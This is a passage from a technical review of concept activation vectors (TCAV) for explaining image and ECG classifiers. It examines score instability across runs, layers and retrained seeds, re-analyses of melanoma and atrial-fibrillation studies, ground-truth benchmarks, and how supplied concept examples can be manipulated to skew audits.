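Aslam and colleagues also attribute the variation of TCAV scores between runs to the choice of classifier. The scores had a lower average standard deviation with the difference of means than with the support vector machine in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on skin lesions, the averages were 0.11 and 0.27. The two exceptions were both on synthetic shapes, and the gap was small in each.

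This explanation is compatible with that of Wenkmann and Garreau, who attribute the variation to borderline inputs, because the two concern different steps of the calculation. The estimator affects how much the CAV changes between draws of reference examples, and borderline inputs affect how much the score changes as a result.

The results in *E-TCAV* are consistent with both explanations. Even with the difference of means, a better estimator, the scores for DenseNet-121 on skin lesions were still unstable, with an average standard deviation of 0.23. Finding out how much of the remaining variation is due to borderline inputs would require keeping the estimator fixed and increasing the number of reference examples, as Wenkmann and Garreau did. At the penultimate layer, all inputs have the same sensitivity. If it is close to zero, they are all borderline, and a slight change in the CAV can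 move the score from 0 to 1.

### Fusing the layers into one vector

Instead of choosing a layer, He and colleagues combine the CAVs from many layers into a single vector. Their method, which they presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, has three stages:

1. For each layer, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This gives the CAVs from all layers the same length, 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet.
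2. They train another network to bring the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together and to separate them from CAVs learned by comparing two random sets.
3. They train a module to weight and merge the results into one global vector. Each layer's decoder then turns this vector back into a CAV for that layer, which the analyst uses to compute scores as usual.

The third stage minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The first, with a weight of 3, is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. The second, with a weight of 1, penalises differences in direction between each layer's new CAV and its original one. Without the second term, CAVs that scored 0.5 at every layer for every concept would be a perfect solution.

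These are the results for the zebra class in two of the three networks tested, given as the mean and standard deviation across layers:

| Network and concept | Separate CAVs | Fused CAV |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, stripes | 0.783 ± 0.185 | 0.699 ± 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet, zigzags | 0.647 ± 0.232 | 0.503 ± 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet, dots | 0.463 ± 0.218 | 0.373 ± 0.019 |
| MobileNetV2, stripes | 0.601 ± 0.145 | 0.600 ± 0.017 |
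| MobileNetV2, zigzags | 0.618 ± 0.095 | 0.628 ± 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2, dots | 0.484 ± 0.130 | 0.408 ± 0.021 |

The standard deviations fall sharply, but the method was trained to reduce them, so the drop is not evidence that the fused CAV is more accurate. If a texture acts in early layers and a race concept in late ones, as the 2018 results suggest, a method that penalises differences between layers will remove this real difference along with the noise. Equal scores also do not make the new CAVs equivalent, because the non-linear units between the layers are still there.

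He and colleagues also say that fusion stops irrelevant concepts from scoring high. In GoogLeNet, the score for zigzags falls to about 0.5. In MobileNetV2, however, zigzags score higher than stripes for zebras both before and after fusion, so the method has made a doubtful ranking more stable. A better test would use a network where researchers already know the layer at which a concept takes effect, and check whether the fused scores still show that effect.

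Fusion helped against manipulation of a single layer. He and colleagues altered the pictures of dots so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of stripes. This raised the ordinary score for dots at that layer from 0.52 to 0.96, but the fused score only from 0.38 to 0.49. The result does not show how well the method would resist an attack on the fused vector itself.

### Choosing layers before seeing the scores

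An analyst can choose layers using only the network's design and the held-out accuracy of the linear classifiers. Neither involves the class inputs, so the analyst chooses without knowing which layer will give the most convenient score. Nicolson and colleagues require at least 90 percent accuracy and focus on layers near the end of the network, where complex concepts are easier to detect and there may be less information irrelevant to the prediction.

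Later layers are worse for some concepts, though. In the melanoma classifier, accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in the later layers, probably because the position of a feature was harder to recover there. The selection should include earlier layers for textures and for concepts defined by their position in the image.

A reasonable plan is to select the layer at the end of each major block, drop those where the concept classifier's accuracy is too low, and write down the list before computing any scores. Layers followed only by linear steps should be left out or reported as a comparison of average logits. Every layer should use the same concept examples and reference sets, so that differences between layers do not come from different draws. Testing several layers also requires the correction described in the section on random concepts.

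The results table should include every layer on the list, including those where the score is not significant. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Layer | Held-out accuracy | Score for stripes | Middle 95% of random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 2 | 91% | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| End of block 3 | 94% | 0.83 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| Middle of block 4 | 96% | 0.17 | 0.24 to 0.77 |

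The first score is within the range of random concepts, so it is not evidence for or against the others. The other two are outside their ranges, one above and one below. Their average is 0.50, which would wrongly suggest that stripes have no influence, so the analyst should report both scores instead of the average. Such reversals occur in real data, including the heart-rhythm study described in the next section.

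Before accepting a reversal between two layers, the analyst can repeat the test at both layers with another estimator and a new set of striped photographs, and synthesise an image from each CAV to check whether either represents something other than stripes. If the reversal persists, the analyst can conclude that the effect of a small step along the CAV depends on the layer. To find out whether stripes raise or lower the zebra logit overall, the analyst has to edit the stripes in the photographs and measure the change in the output, which doesn't depend on a choice of layer.

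## Repeating the analysis on retrained models and re-examining published results

All the checks so far concern a single trained network. Running the analysis 500 times estimates that network's score precisely, but doesn't show how the score would differ if the network were retrained with another model seed, the random number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data.

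Retraining can change the result because different solutions often fit the training data equally well. Suppose every zebra in the training photographs has both stripes and an upright mane, no other animal has either, and the zebra logit is w₁ × stripes + w₂ × mane. Setting (w₁, w₂) to (4, 0), (0, 4) or (−1, 5) gives the same logits for every training photograph. The three networks are equally accurate on similar photographs, but stripes raise the logit in the first, have no effect in the second and lower it in the third. The model seed can determine which solution training produces.

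An audit of one deployed model does not require repeating the analysis on retrained models. If a hospital wants to know whether its own classifier responds to rulers in skin photographs, only that classifier's weights matter, and the audit holds until somebody retrains the classifier. But a claim that a kind of network uses a concept, or that a concept is useful for a task, needs evidence from several trained networks.

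### The heart-rhythm study

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) retrained a network and repeated a full concept analysis on each copy. Their small convolutional network, AFNet, detects atrial fibrillation (AF), a heart rhythm disorder, in ECG recordings. The data are 84 recordings, each about a day long, cut into ten-second windows. On patients outside its training data, the network reached an AUC of 0.976, meaning that it scores a random AF window higher than a random window without AF 97.6 percent of the time.

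The three concepts were irregular spacing of the heartbeats, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and closeness in time to a change of rhythm. Jennah and colleagues selected the examples using the database's annotations and tested each concept after the second, third and fourth of the network's four blocks, giving nine combinations of concept and depth.

They made 200 runs for each combination. In each run, they drew up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 comparison windows, and trained a CAV on them by logistic regression. A second CAV, trained on randomly labelled windows, provided the baseline. Because they redrew the concept examples for each run, the runs did not share the fixed set that makes the original t-test unreliable. They compared the two groups of 200 scores using a permutation test with 10,000 resamples, and corrected for the nine comparisons using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.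 With this many runs, a difference of 0.06 between the averages would be significant if the scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 0.3.

In the first network, eight of the nine results were significant. The exception was ectopic beats at the final depth. Irregular spacing and ectopic beats both raised the AF score at the early depth and lowered it at the middle one.

Irregular heartbeats are a defining feature of AF, so a CAV for irregularity might simply separate AF windows from the rest. To rule this out, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every CAV using only windows without AF. Six results stayed the same and three changed:

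- At the final depth, irregular spacing went from negative to positive.
- At the final depth, ectopic beats became significant, with a positive effect.
- At the middle depth, the rhythm-change concept lost its significance.

They do not claim that the new results are closer to the truth, because removing the AF windows may also have changed the CAVs in other ways. The control also does not account for differences between patients or recordings.

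They then trained four more copies of the network with different model seeds, keeping the data split and all other settings fixed, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table gives the direction of each effect, with non-significant results in brackets. Seed 42 is the original network, the reference.

| Concept | Depth | 42 | 123 | 7 | 999 | 2024 | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
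| Irregular spacing | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Irregular spacing | Middle | − | − | + | + | (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular spacing | Final | + | (−) | + | (−) | + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | + | + | + | Reversal |
| Ectopic beats | Final | + | (−) | + | + | + | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | − | − | − | + | Reversal |
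| Rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − | − | − | − | Replicates |
| Rhythm change | Final | − | (+) | − | + | + | Reversal |

The authors count a result as replicated if it is significant in the same direction in all five networks. They count it as a reversal if it is significant in the reference network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other. All other results are inconclusive. They report three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals.

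One of the three replications, the effect of the rhythm-change concept at the middle depth, does not meet this rule because it was not significant in the reference network. It should count as inconclusive, so the correct totals are two replications, three inconclusive results and four reversals. The mistake hides a fairly stable result, since the effect was negative in all five networks and significant in four.

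The number of reversals also depends on which network is the reference. With seed 123 or 2024 as the reference, the same rule gives three reversals instead of four. Jennah and colleagues correctly report that all four reversals remain if the rule requires two networks to disagree with the reference. They add that requiring three would leave only one, but the table shows two: ectopic beats at the middle depth and rhythm change at the early depth.

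Two details make the directions harder to interpret. The authors define the third concept as proximity to a rhythm change but label it "distance to rhythm change" in their results, so it is unclear whether a plus sign means that the AF score rises near a change or far from one. This does not affect the comparison between seeds. Also, only average pooling and the classification head follow the fourth block. If the head is a single linear step, the final depth is one of those layers where each run scores 0 or 1, so a change of sign there may reflect a small change in the network.

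The study shows that a result can be significant, survive a control for the diagnosis and still reverse after retraining, as happened with the rhythm-change concept at the final depth. However, it covers one small network, one dataset and five seeds, and it appeared in a minor journal, where the reviewers evidently missed the miscount. Jennah and colleagues say that five networks cannot establish how often such reversals occur.

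Other kinds of explanation may be more stable. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) compares attribution maps, which show the parts of an input that matter to the output, for two networks that predict which protein fragments an immune-cell receptor recognises. The maps looked similar across three model seeds. The comparison with CAVs is loose because two networks can rely on the same part of an input even if a concept found there raises the output in one and lowers it in the other.

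### The melanoma application

Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of CAVs with a different network and different training data. In the original paper, *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), Yan, Yu and colleagues aimed to stop melanoma classifiers from relying on artefacts such as rulers and dark corners. They learned CAVs for 12 clinical findings and five artefacts, using 70 images with and 70 without each concept. They then replaced the top of the network with a layer that predicts melanoma from an image's concept scores, and trained this layer to ignore a given artefact.

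To test the method, Yan and colleagues assembled 3,576 images in five sets. In each set, all the training images of one class had the same artefact, but the artefact did not reliably indicate the class in the test images. Average accuracy over five random seeds rose from 60.9 to 83.2 percent for melanomas with dark corners, but only from 60.6 to 62.2 percent for air pockets. For rulers, it rose from 77.9 to 80.4 percent, but the reported uncertainty exceeded six points for both figures. Yan and colleagues also claimed that the corrected model bases its predictions on meaningful clinical concepts.

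That second claim requires the clinical CAVs to represent the findings they are named after. Their accuracy on test images was between 62.5 and 77.5 percent, compared with 100 percent for all five artefact CAVs. Nearly all the clinical figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests test sets of 40 images. In that case, 62.5 percent is 25 correct out of 40, and guessing would score at least that high about 8 percent of the time.

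Nicolson and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment because its training data were not public. They trained a ResNet-50 on a similar public collection, reaching an AUC of 0.91 on it, and learned CAVs from derm7pt, the labelled collection of skin images used in the original experiment. They labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand. They also tested several layers and computed TCAV scores from 30 CAVs per concept, whereas the original experiment used one layer and no TCAV scores.

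It was unclear which negative examples Yan and colleagues had used, so Nicolson and colleagues tried two kinds. The clinical CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate with random images, and 60 to 75 percent accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the finding. The CAVs for artefacts reached 80 to 90 percent.

The poor result with random images may come partly from how common the findings are. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) used 823 derm7pt images for an earlier analysis, and 390 of them had irregular dots or globules. If random images contain this finding equally often, even a perfect detector would be right only about 76 percent of the time, because its correct detections in nearly half of the "negative" images would count as errors.

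Using images without the finding solves this problem but changes what the CAV means. Let r, i and a be the average activations for images with regular blood vessels, irregular blood vessels and no visible vessels. If the CAVs are differences of means, they are

r − a = m + d

i − a = m − d

where m = (r + i)/2 − a is the step from no vessels to vessels of either kind, and d = (r − i)/2 is half the step from irregular to regular. The dot product of the two CAVs is ‖m‖² − ‖d‖². It is positive if the presence of vessels changes the activation more than their regularity does, and both CAVs then mostly represent "vessels". An analyst interested in regularity should use a relative CAV, r − i.

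The CAVs for regular and irregular vessels had a similarity of 0.11, while the CAV for regular vessels had zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Sharing negative images can also produce some similarity, since two difference-of-means CAVs learned from pure noise, with the same negatives and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The value of 0.11 therefore doesn't show how much the presence of vessels contributes to the similarity, but neither vessel presence nor shared negatives as an explanation supports the names of the CAVs.

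The TCAV scores themselves looked plausible. Atypical and irregular findings had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, many scores agreed across layers, and the pattern was similar with both kinds of negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can give meaningful scores, because one set detects the findings poorly and the other doesn't seem to represent them.

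They consider the CAVs for artefacts usable. The CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image, so they randomly flipped the examples, which improved accuracy and made more scores significant. Even then, they found only weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners, and the result for rulers was inconclusive because the results from different layers conflicted.

Yan and colleagues can defend their main result well, because they measured the gain in accuracy directly on test images and their CAVs perfectly detected the artefact to be ignored. The re-analysis also used another network and a score they never relied on. This defence does not extend to their claim about clinical reasoning, since their own accuracy figures for the clinical concepts are low too. More examples would probably not have helped much, because accuracy in their tests levelled off at around 75 examples.

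### Other re-analyses

The conclusion sometimes stays the same when the examples change. Lucieri and colleagues analysed one layer of a skin-lesion network with CAVs from two collections, derm7pt and the much smaller PH², which has 200 images. With both, typical pigment networks and regular dots counted towards "naevus" (a mole), and findings associated with melanoma counted towards "melanoma". The comparison excludes PH² concepts whose classifiers were less than 55 percent accurate.

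The agreement may have a simpler explanation than clinical reasoning. Findings that suggest melanoma are more common in melanoma images, so a CAV that only separates melanomas from moles could give the expected directions with either collection. Rebuilding the CAVs from images with a single diagnosis, as Jennah and colleagues did for AF, would test this. Lucieri and colleagues also analysed only one network from a competition entry that combined seven, trained on different subsets of the data. Running the same examples through the other six would be an unusually easy replication and would show whether the result depends on the network.

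Changing the statistical test may cast doubt on the significance of the original scores without changing the scores themselves. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* reconstructs two of the 2018 experiments on GoogLeNet. Every TCAV result was significant under the original t-test, so significance could not distinguish layers where a concept mattered from layers where it did not. The paper's own method changes both the score and the test, and it found significant effects only at some layers. The paper was promoting this method as a rival to TCAV, and it acknowledges that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras. The reconstruction therefore weakens the original evidence but does not show that any particular conclusion was false.

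Kim and colleagues could reply that their 500 runs were meant to test one trained network, and that the weaknesses of the t-test are not an argument against CAVs. Kim also co-wrote *Best of both worlds* (2021), which combines TCAV with integrated gradients and reports better agreement with known answers than the original method. This improves the score for a given network, but the result may still change when the network is retrained.

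*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* started from the original code to re-test a 2023 method that uses concept vectors to turn a network's internal representation into a set of concept weights. It largely confirmed that the converted models keep most of their performance and do not need a labelled concept dataset. It did not confirm the third claim, that users can improve a model by editing its concept weights. Parts of the original code were missing and the replicators had to write them, so differences between the two implementations could explain this result. However, Yan and colleagues had also found one form of editing ineffective on their dark-corner images, because it reduced accuracy for the other class.

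The order of the concepts can differ between architectures, as it did for stripes and zigzags in GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2. He and colleagues conclude that different architectures emphasise different features. They may be right, but comparing one trained network per architecture cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the model seed. That would require training several networks of each architecture with different seeds.

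### How many retrained models a claim needs

Two networks are enough to refute the claim that a concept always raises the output, provided that both results are reliable and point in opposite directions. Supporting a general claim takes more. Suppose the analyst predicts the direction in advance and finds it in every retrained network. The binomial distribution then gives the smallest share of all such networks that is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

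| Retrained networks, all in agreement | Lower limit for the share with this direction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If all five networks agree, the result therefore supports little more than a claim about "most networks trained this way". The evidence is weaker still if no direction was predicted, because five networks would all agree by chance once in 16 tries, as often as five coin tosses all land on the same side. Testing nine combinations of concept and depth gives nine chances for such an agreement. Ten networks are a sensible minimum for a modest general claim, and about 30 must all agree to support the claim that at least nine in ten networks behave the same way. A general claim is still possible with a few disagreements. If 18 of 20 networks agree, the lower limit on the proportion that behave the same way is about 72 percent.

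To combine the results, the analyst should treat each network as one observation, however many runs it received. If B is the variance of the true scores between networks, W the variance between runs on one network, M the number of networks and s the number of independent runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

B/M + W/(Ms)

More runs per network reduce only the error from variation between runs. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between networks and 0.10 between runs on the same network. Five networks with 200 runs each give a standard error of 0.067 for the mean score. Twenty networks with ten runs each give 0.034 and require a fifth as many CAVs. Pooling the 1,000 scores from the five networks as if they were independent would give a standard error of about 0.006, less than a tenth of the correct value.

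A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the concept, layer, estimator and expected direction before retraining.
2. Train M networks with different model seeds and check that they all perform the task about equally well.
3. Learn new CAVs for each network, because a CAV from one network has no meaning in another's activation space. Use the same concept examples, reference sets and class inputs throughout, so that differences come from the networks.
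4. Compute one multi-run score per network and compare it with random concepts in that network.
5. Report all M scores, their average and a confidence interval based on the spread between networks.

The individual scores matter because opposite effects in different networks can cancel out in the average, as they can between layers. Combining the p-values instead can be misleading. Fisher's method, the best-known way to combine them, tests whether the concept matters in at least one network, so a single strong result can make the combined p-value significant.

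The retrained networks should differ in whatever ways the claim is meant to generalize across. Changing only the model seed supports a claim about networks trained on the same patients with the same settings. A claim about AF detectors in general would also need other patients, recording devices and architectures. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network may understate the variation, because the copies all start from the same learned features.

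Retraining a large language model even twice is usually impractical, though a small ECG network can be retrained 30 times. Researchers can sometimes use independently trained public models instead, although these differ in more than the seed. If there are none, the result applies only to the model tested, and the report should name its exact version.

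## Checking the method where the right answer is known

A score can be consistent across draws, layers and retrained networks and still be wrong. If the striped photographs in every set also show grass, 30 retrained networks that respond to grass may all give "stripes" a high score. To find an error that every run shares, researchers need a network whose use of the concept they know by other means.

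### Knowing what a network uses

Synthetic data alone does not establish the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that rate the importance of each input feature, argues that a ground truth derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only when paired with a handcrafted model, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. The three zebra networks in the previous section, for example, gave the same logits but weighted stripes and manes differently. *XAI-Units* therefore pairs each of its synthetic tables with a handcrafted model that has perfect accuracy.

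Handcrafted models are less suitable for testing TCAV. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews earlier proposals, including one that replaces the trained model with explicit rules, but rules have no layers from which to learn a CAV. A hand-built network has layers, but its builder would probably give each concept its own unit. The CAV would then be easy to find, and the test would mostly check whether the code works.

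The usual compromise is to train an ordinary network on controlled data and then change the inputs to confirm which features it uses. The review gives the example of FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Removing a wing and measuring the change in the output shows whether the network relies on the wing, regardless of what one would expect from the training data.

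### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their 2018 paper. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. A noise parameter p set the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. At p = 0 every picture of a cab was captioned "cab", so a network could classify it from the picture, the caption or both. At p = 1 the captions carried no information about the class.

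They trained four networks, each with a different p, and tested them on pictures without captions. A network's accuracy should stay high if it had learned to recognise the objects and fall if it had learned to read the captions. They compared these accuracies with the TCAV scores for an image concept and a caption concept in each class. The examples for the image concept were pictures of the class, and those for the caption concept were captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

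For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks, and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in each. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image. Accuracy without captions and the image concept's score both rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores closely match what they call the approximate ground truth.

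The cucumber result is more informative than the cab result, because a method that always favoured pictures over captions would have passed the cab test but couldn't have followed the change in the cucumber networks. Two classes and four networks give only eight comparisons, and Kim and colleagues judged the match from charts, without a measure of agreement.

Accuracy without captions is also an incomplete measure, because it shows whether the picture is sufficient, not whether the network ignores the caption. Suppose the picture and the caption each add 3 to the correct logit. Removing the caption leaves the correct class well ahead, so accuracy stays high even though the caption supplied half the evidence. Testing pictures with the wrong caption, such as a cab labelled "cucumber", would reveal this, but TCAV scores would not, because a small step towards either concept raises the logit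 and both would score 1.

The concepts were also easy, because a caption has a fixed place and a distinctive appearance, and the experimenters could separate it completely from the rest of the image. Success with captions is therefore weak evidence that the method works for a concept such as "irregular blood vessels".

### Fifty people and the saliency maps

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test whether saliency maps would lead people to the right answer. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them maps from the networks trained with p = 0 and p = 1. The maps came from two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image.

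Each person completed six tasks on one network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the person saw four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, each on a ten-point scale. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

People's ratings identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. For cabs in the network without caption noise, they rated the caption as more important, although the picture mattered more. People were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

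The 52 percent figure comes from 300 judgements, six from each of 50 people. Its standard error would be about three percentage points if the judgements were independent, but is somewhat larger in practice because each person made several. The result is therefore compatible with guessing or with a small benefit from the maps.

The study is good evidence that untrained readers could not tell from these maps which concept mattered. It does not show that the same people would have done better with TCAV, because they saw no TCAV scores. The researchers read the scores themselves, already knowing the right answer. Picking the larger of two numbers is easier than interpreting a map, so a second group given the scores would probably have done well whenever the scores were right. Whether readers would notice a wrong score is a harder and more useful question. A single number gives them little reason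 to suspect an error, while a map at least shows which part of the picture it highlights.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Kim also built a larger test bed with Mengjiao Yang, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* and often called BIM in later papers. The two researchers cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing, or 100,000 in total, each with an object label and a scene label.

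They trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then removed either the objects or the scenes from the test images:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy. Each network evidently needed only what its labels described, so a dog must matter more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim claim to know only this relative importance, not how much a dog matters to either network. A good method should therefore give dogs a clearly higher score in the object network.

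TCAV did this better than the six saliency methods in the comparison, with the largest difference between the two networks. GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image using a late layer of the network, was a close second.

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes always contained a dog. The dog identified the class when only bamboo forests had one, but was no help when all ten classes did. They also measured how much accuracy each network lost on bamboo forests when the dog was removed. TCAV scores tracked this loss more closely than any other method's scores did.

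That loss fell abruptly, however, from between 14 and 21 percentage points when up to six classes contained dogs to no more than 2 points when seven or more did. A method could therefore get a high correlation by separating the first six networks from the last four, without ranking the networks within each group correctly.

Yang and Kim compared 100 scenes that contained a pasted dog with 100 scenes that had no pasted object. The dogs appeared in all kinds of scene, so the background did not indicate whether a dog was present. This also avoided one of the main difficulties with real photographs of dogs, which tend to have similar backgrounds, such as lawns and living rooms.

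The benchmark does not test whether a score from a single network can be trusted, which is what someone auditing one network most needs to know. A score of 0.95 in the object network and 0.70 in the scene network would count as a success, yet an auditor who saw only the 0.70 might conclude that the scene network relies on dogs. Yang and Kim's two other measures look for false positives within one network, but they compare maps of individual images and so do not apply to TCAV, which describes a whole class.

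### What Elements can and cannot settle

Nicolson and colleagues designed Elements, their dataset of synthetic shapes, partly because BIM cannot show whether a network uses a concept or how it represents related concepts. Each image contains four shapes, which in the standard version come in six colours, five outlines and three textures. Every combination of two or three properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", so one image usually belongs to several classes.

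This design makes it hard for a network to succeed without using the intended concepts. To distinguish striped squares from striped circles and spotted squares, it has to represent both shape and texture. It also has to represent which texture belongs to which shape, because an image with a striped circle and a plain square contains stripes and a square but no striped square.

Nicolson and colleagues set how the labels depend on the concepts, and they distinguish this from how the network's output depends on them. They argue that the two match if the network is accurate enough, and their network classified 99.98 percent of the validation examples correctly. The argument is strong for the concepts that define a class but weaker for the others, because a network could give a little weight to a colour that doesn't define the class without making any mistakes.

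The design also determines which scores are correct. For the class "striped triangles", stripes and triangles should score high. A concept that makes the class less likely should score low, and one that carries no information should not score significantly differently from random concepts. TCAV met this standard when colour, shape and texture varied independently in the training images. It also succeeded in BIM, but this test was harder because the method had to identify the relevant concepts within a single network.

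By this standard, each of the two failures described earlier also includes a wrong score. Red should not have scored high for striped triangles. Of the two contradictory results for "cross" and "solid red squares", the positive one was wrong because crosses are not part of that class. Classifier accuracy was high at both layers, so it would not have identified the misleading score.

These individual examples do not give an error rate. The design fixes the expected result for every pair of concept and class, so a researcher could compute all the scores and count the wrong ones. The resulting error rate would be more useful to an auditor than more examples of either kind, but it would apply only to simple shapes on which the network makes almost no mistakes.

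This test is looser with real photographs. Aslam and colleagues use a collection of celebrity portraits in which 99.35 percent of the blonde people wear no necktie. They expect a necktie to make a network that predicts hair colour less likely to answer "blonde", which should give a low score. The percentage means little without the same figure for people with other hair colours, who may also rarely wear neckties. Even a strong association would show only that the network could have used neckties.

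### A control for one's own analysis

An analyst can build a small test of this kind from the data at hand. The analyst makes two copies of the training set and chooses a mark that is easy to add, such as a printed word. The mark goes on every image of one class in the first copy, and on the same number of images, spread evenly over all classes, in the second. The analyst then trains a network on each copy and removes the mark from marked test images to confirm that only the first network depends on it.

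The complete TCAV procedure should then give the mark a high score in the first network and a score within the range of random concepts in the second. A failure in the first network means the procedure can miss a concept the network uses, and a failure in the second means it can find one the network doesn't use. The mark should resemble the real concept as closely as possible. A printed word is a reasonable stand-in for a ruler in a skin photograph, but a poor one for an irregular outline.

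### A doctor's judgement as the yardstick

In medicine, an expert's opinion is often the nearest thing to a known answer. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment.

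For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade scored high, and a sign with no diagnostic value scored low. For grade 1, the network seemed to differ from the doctors. Microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a finding typical of grade 2, which the paper abbreviates as HMA.

Kim and colleagues interpreted the disagreement as a fault in the network. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, which they considered consistent with it being too sensitive to HMA. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

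This is weaker evidence than the caption experiment because a doctor knows how to grade the disease but not how the network grades it. A network can reach the right grade from signs that no doctor uses, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the doctor. TCAV was also unlikely to fail this test, because agreement with the doctor counted in its favour while disagreement counted against the network.

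The network's known errors provide some independent support, but the explanation is incomplete. A high score for grade 1 means a small step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself makes grade 1 more likely. If the network chooses the grade with the highest logit, HMA pushes mild cases into grade 2 only if it raises the grade 2 logit more than the grade 1 logit. Reducing only HMA's effect on grade 1, as the doctor suggested, could make the error more frequent.

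The relevant quantity is the sensitivity of the grade 2 logit minus the grade 1 logit on photographs of mild cases. Entanglement is another possible explanation, because a CAV for HMA may also respond to microaneurysms. One could test the explanation without relying on the CAV or the doctor by digitally removing HMA from a few dozen photographs and recording how often the grade changed.

### Manipulated examples

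The people who chose the examples in all of these tests wanted a correct answer, but in an audit the examples may come from a company that prefers a particular result. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that whoever supplies the concept examples can largely determine the score without changing the network or the photographs of the class.

Barely visible changes to the concept examples, of at most 3 percent of each pixel's range, made the network's activations for one concept resemble those for another. A CAV labelled "corgi" could then point towards a honeycomb texture, although a person looking at the examples would still see only corgis.

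After the manipulation, corgis, dumbbells and a bubbly texture all appeared more important to the class "honeycomb" at every layer shown. Altered pictures of scaly textures instead made scales appear much less important to several classes of snake, though the size of the drop varied by class and layer.

Brown and Kvinge repeated each analysis with 70 sets of random reference images, and the confidence intervals show that the effect did not depend on which set was used. The false results were repeatable, so the usual multi-run test would have supported them.

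They measured the average sensitivity, not the share of positive sensitivities, so their figures don't translate directly into TCAV scores. The experiment by He and colleagues described earlier gives a better idea of the size, since altering the pictures of dots nearly doubled their ordinary score at one layer.

Keeping the network secret offers limited protection. Changes computed on one image classifier also made stripes look less important for recognizing zebras in two networks of other designs, except in one block of one network. Random noise in the concept examples also shifted the results, so an honest analyst with poor-quality images could run into the same weakness.

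The choice of reference examples is another weakness. In their earlier paper on CAVs, Schnoor and colleagues point out that this choice is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the CAV. They constructed a worst case for a small image classifier by manipulating the CAV to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards positive or negative values. Their histograms show clear shifts, but they worked directly with activations and did not produce photographs that would have the same effect. They leave a general study of robustness to future work.

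In some layers, choosing which unaltered photographs to use may be enough to manipulate the score, and inspecting the files would not reveal it. At a layer followed only by linear steps, the difference-of-means score depends only on which set of examples has the higher average logit. Choosing reference photographs with very low zebra logits can therefore make almost any concept appear to favour "zebra".

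The best defence is for the auditor to choose both the concept examples and the reference examples. If that is impossible, the auditor should at least draw the reference examples at random from a documented pool and ask for the original concept files, with their sources and a record of any processing. Comparing the files with copies from those sources can reveal small pixel changes.

The auditor should also collect a few dozen new pictures of the concept and check that the supplied CAV recognises them. A "corgi" CAV that really represents honeycombs will probably fail on clean pictures of corgis, even if it does well on the supplier's own test images. The auditor should then train another CAV on the new pictures and check that it gives a similar score. If the two scores differ by more than scores from two independent collections normally would, the auditor should set the supplied result aside,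 whether the cause is tampering or unrepresentative photographs.
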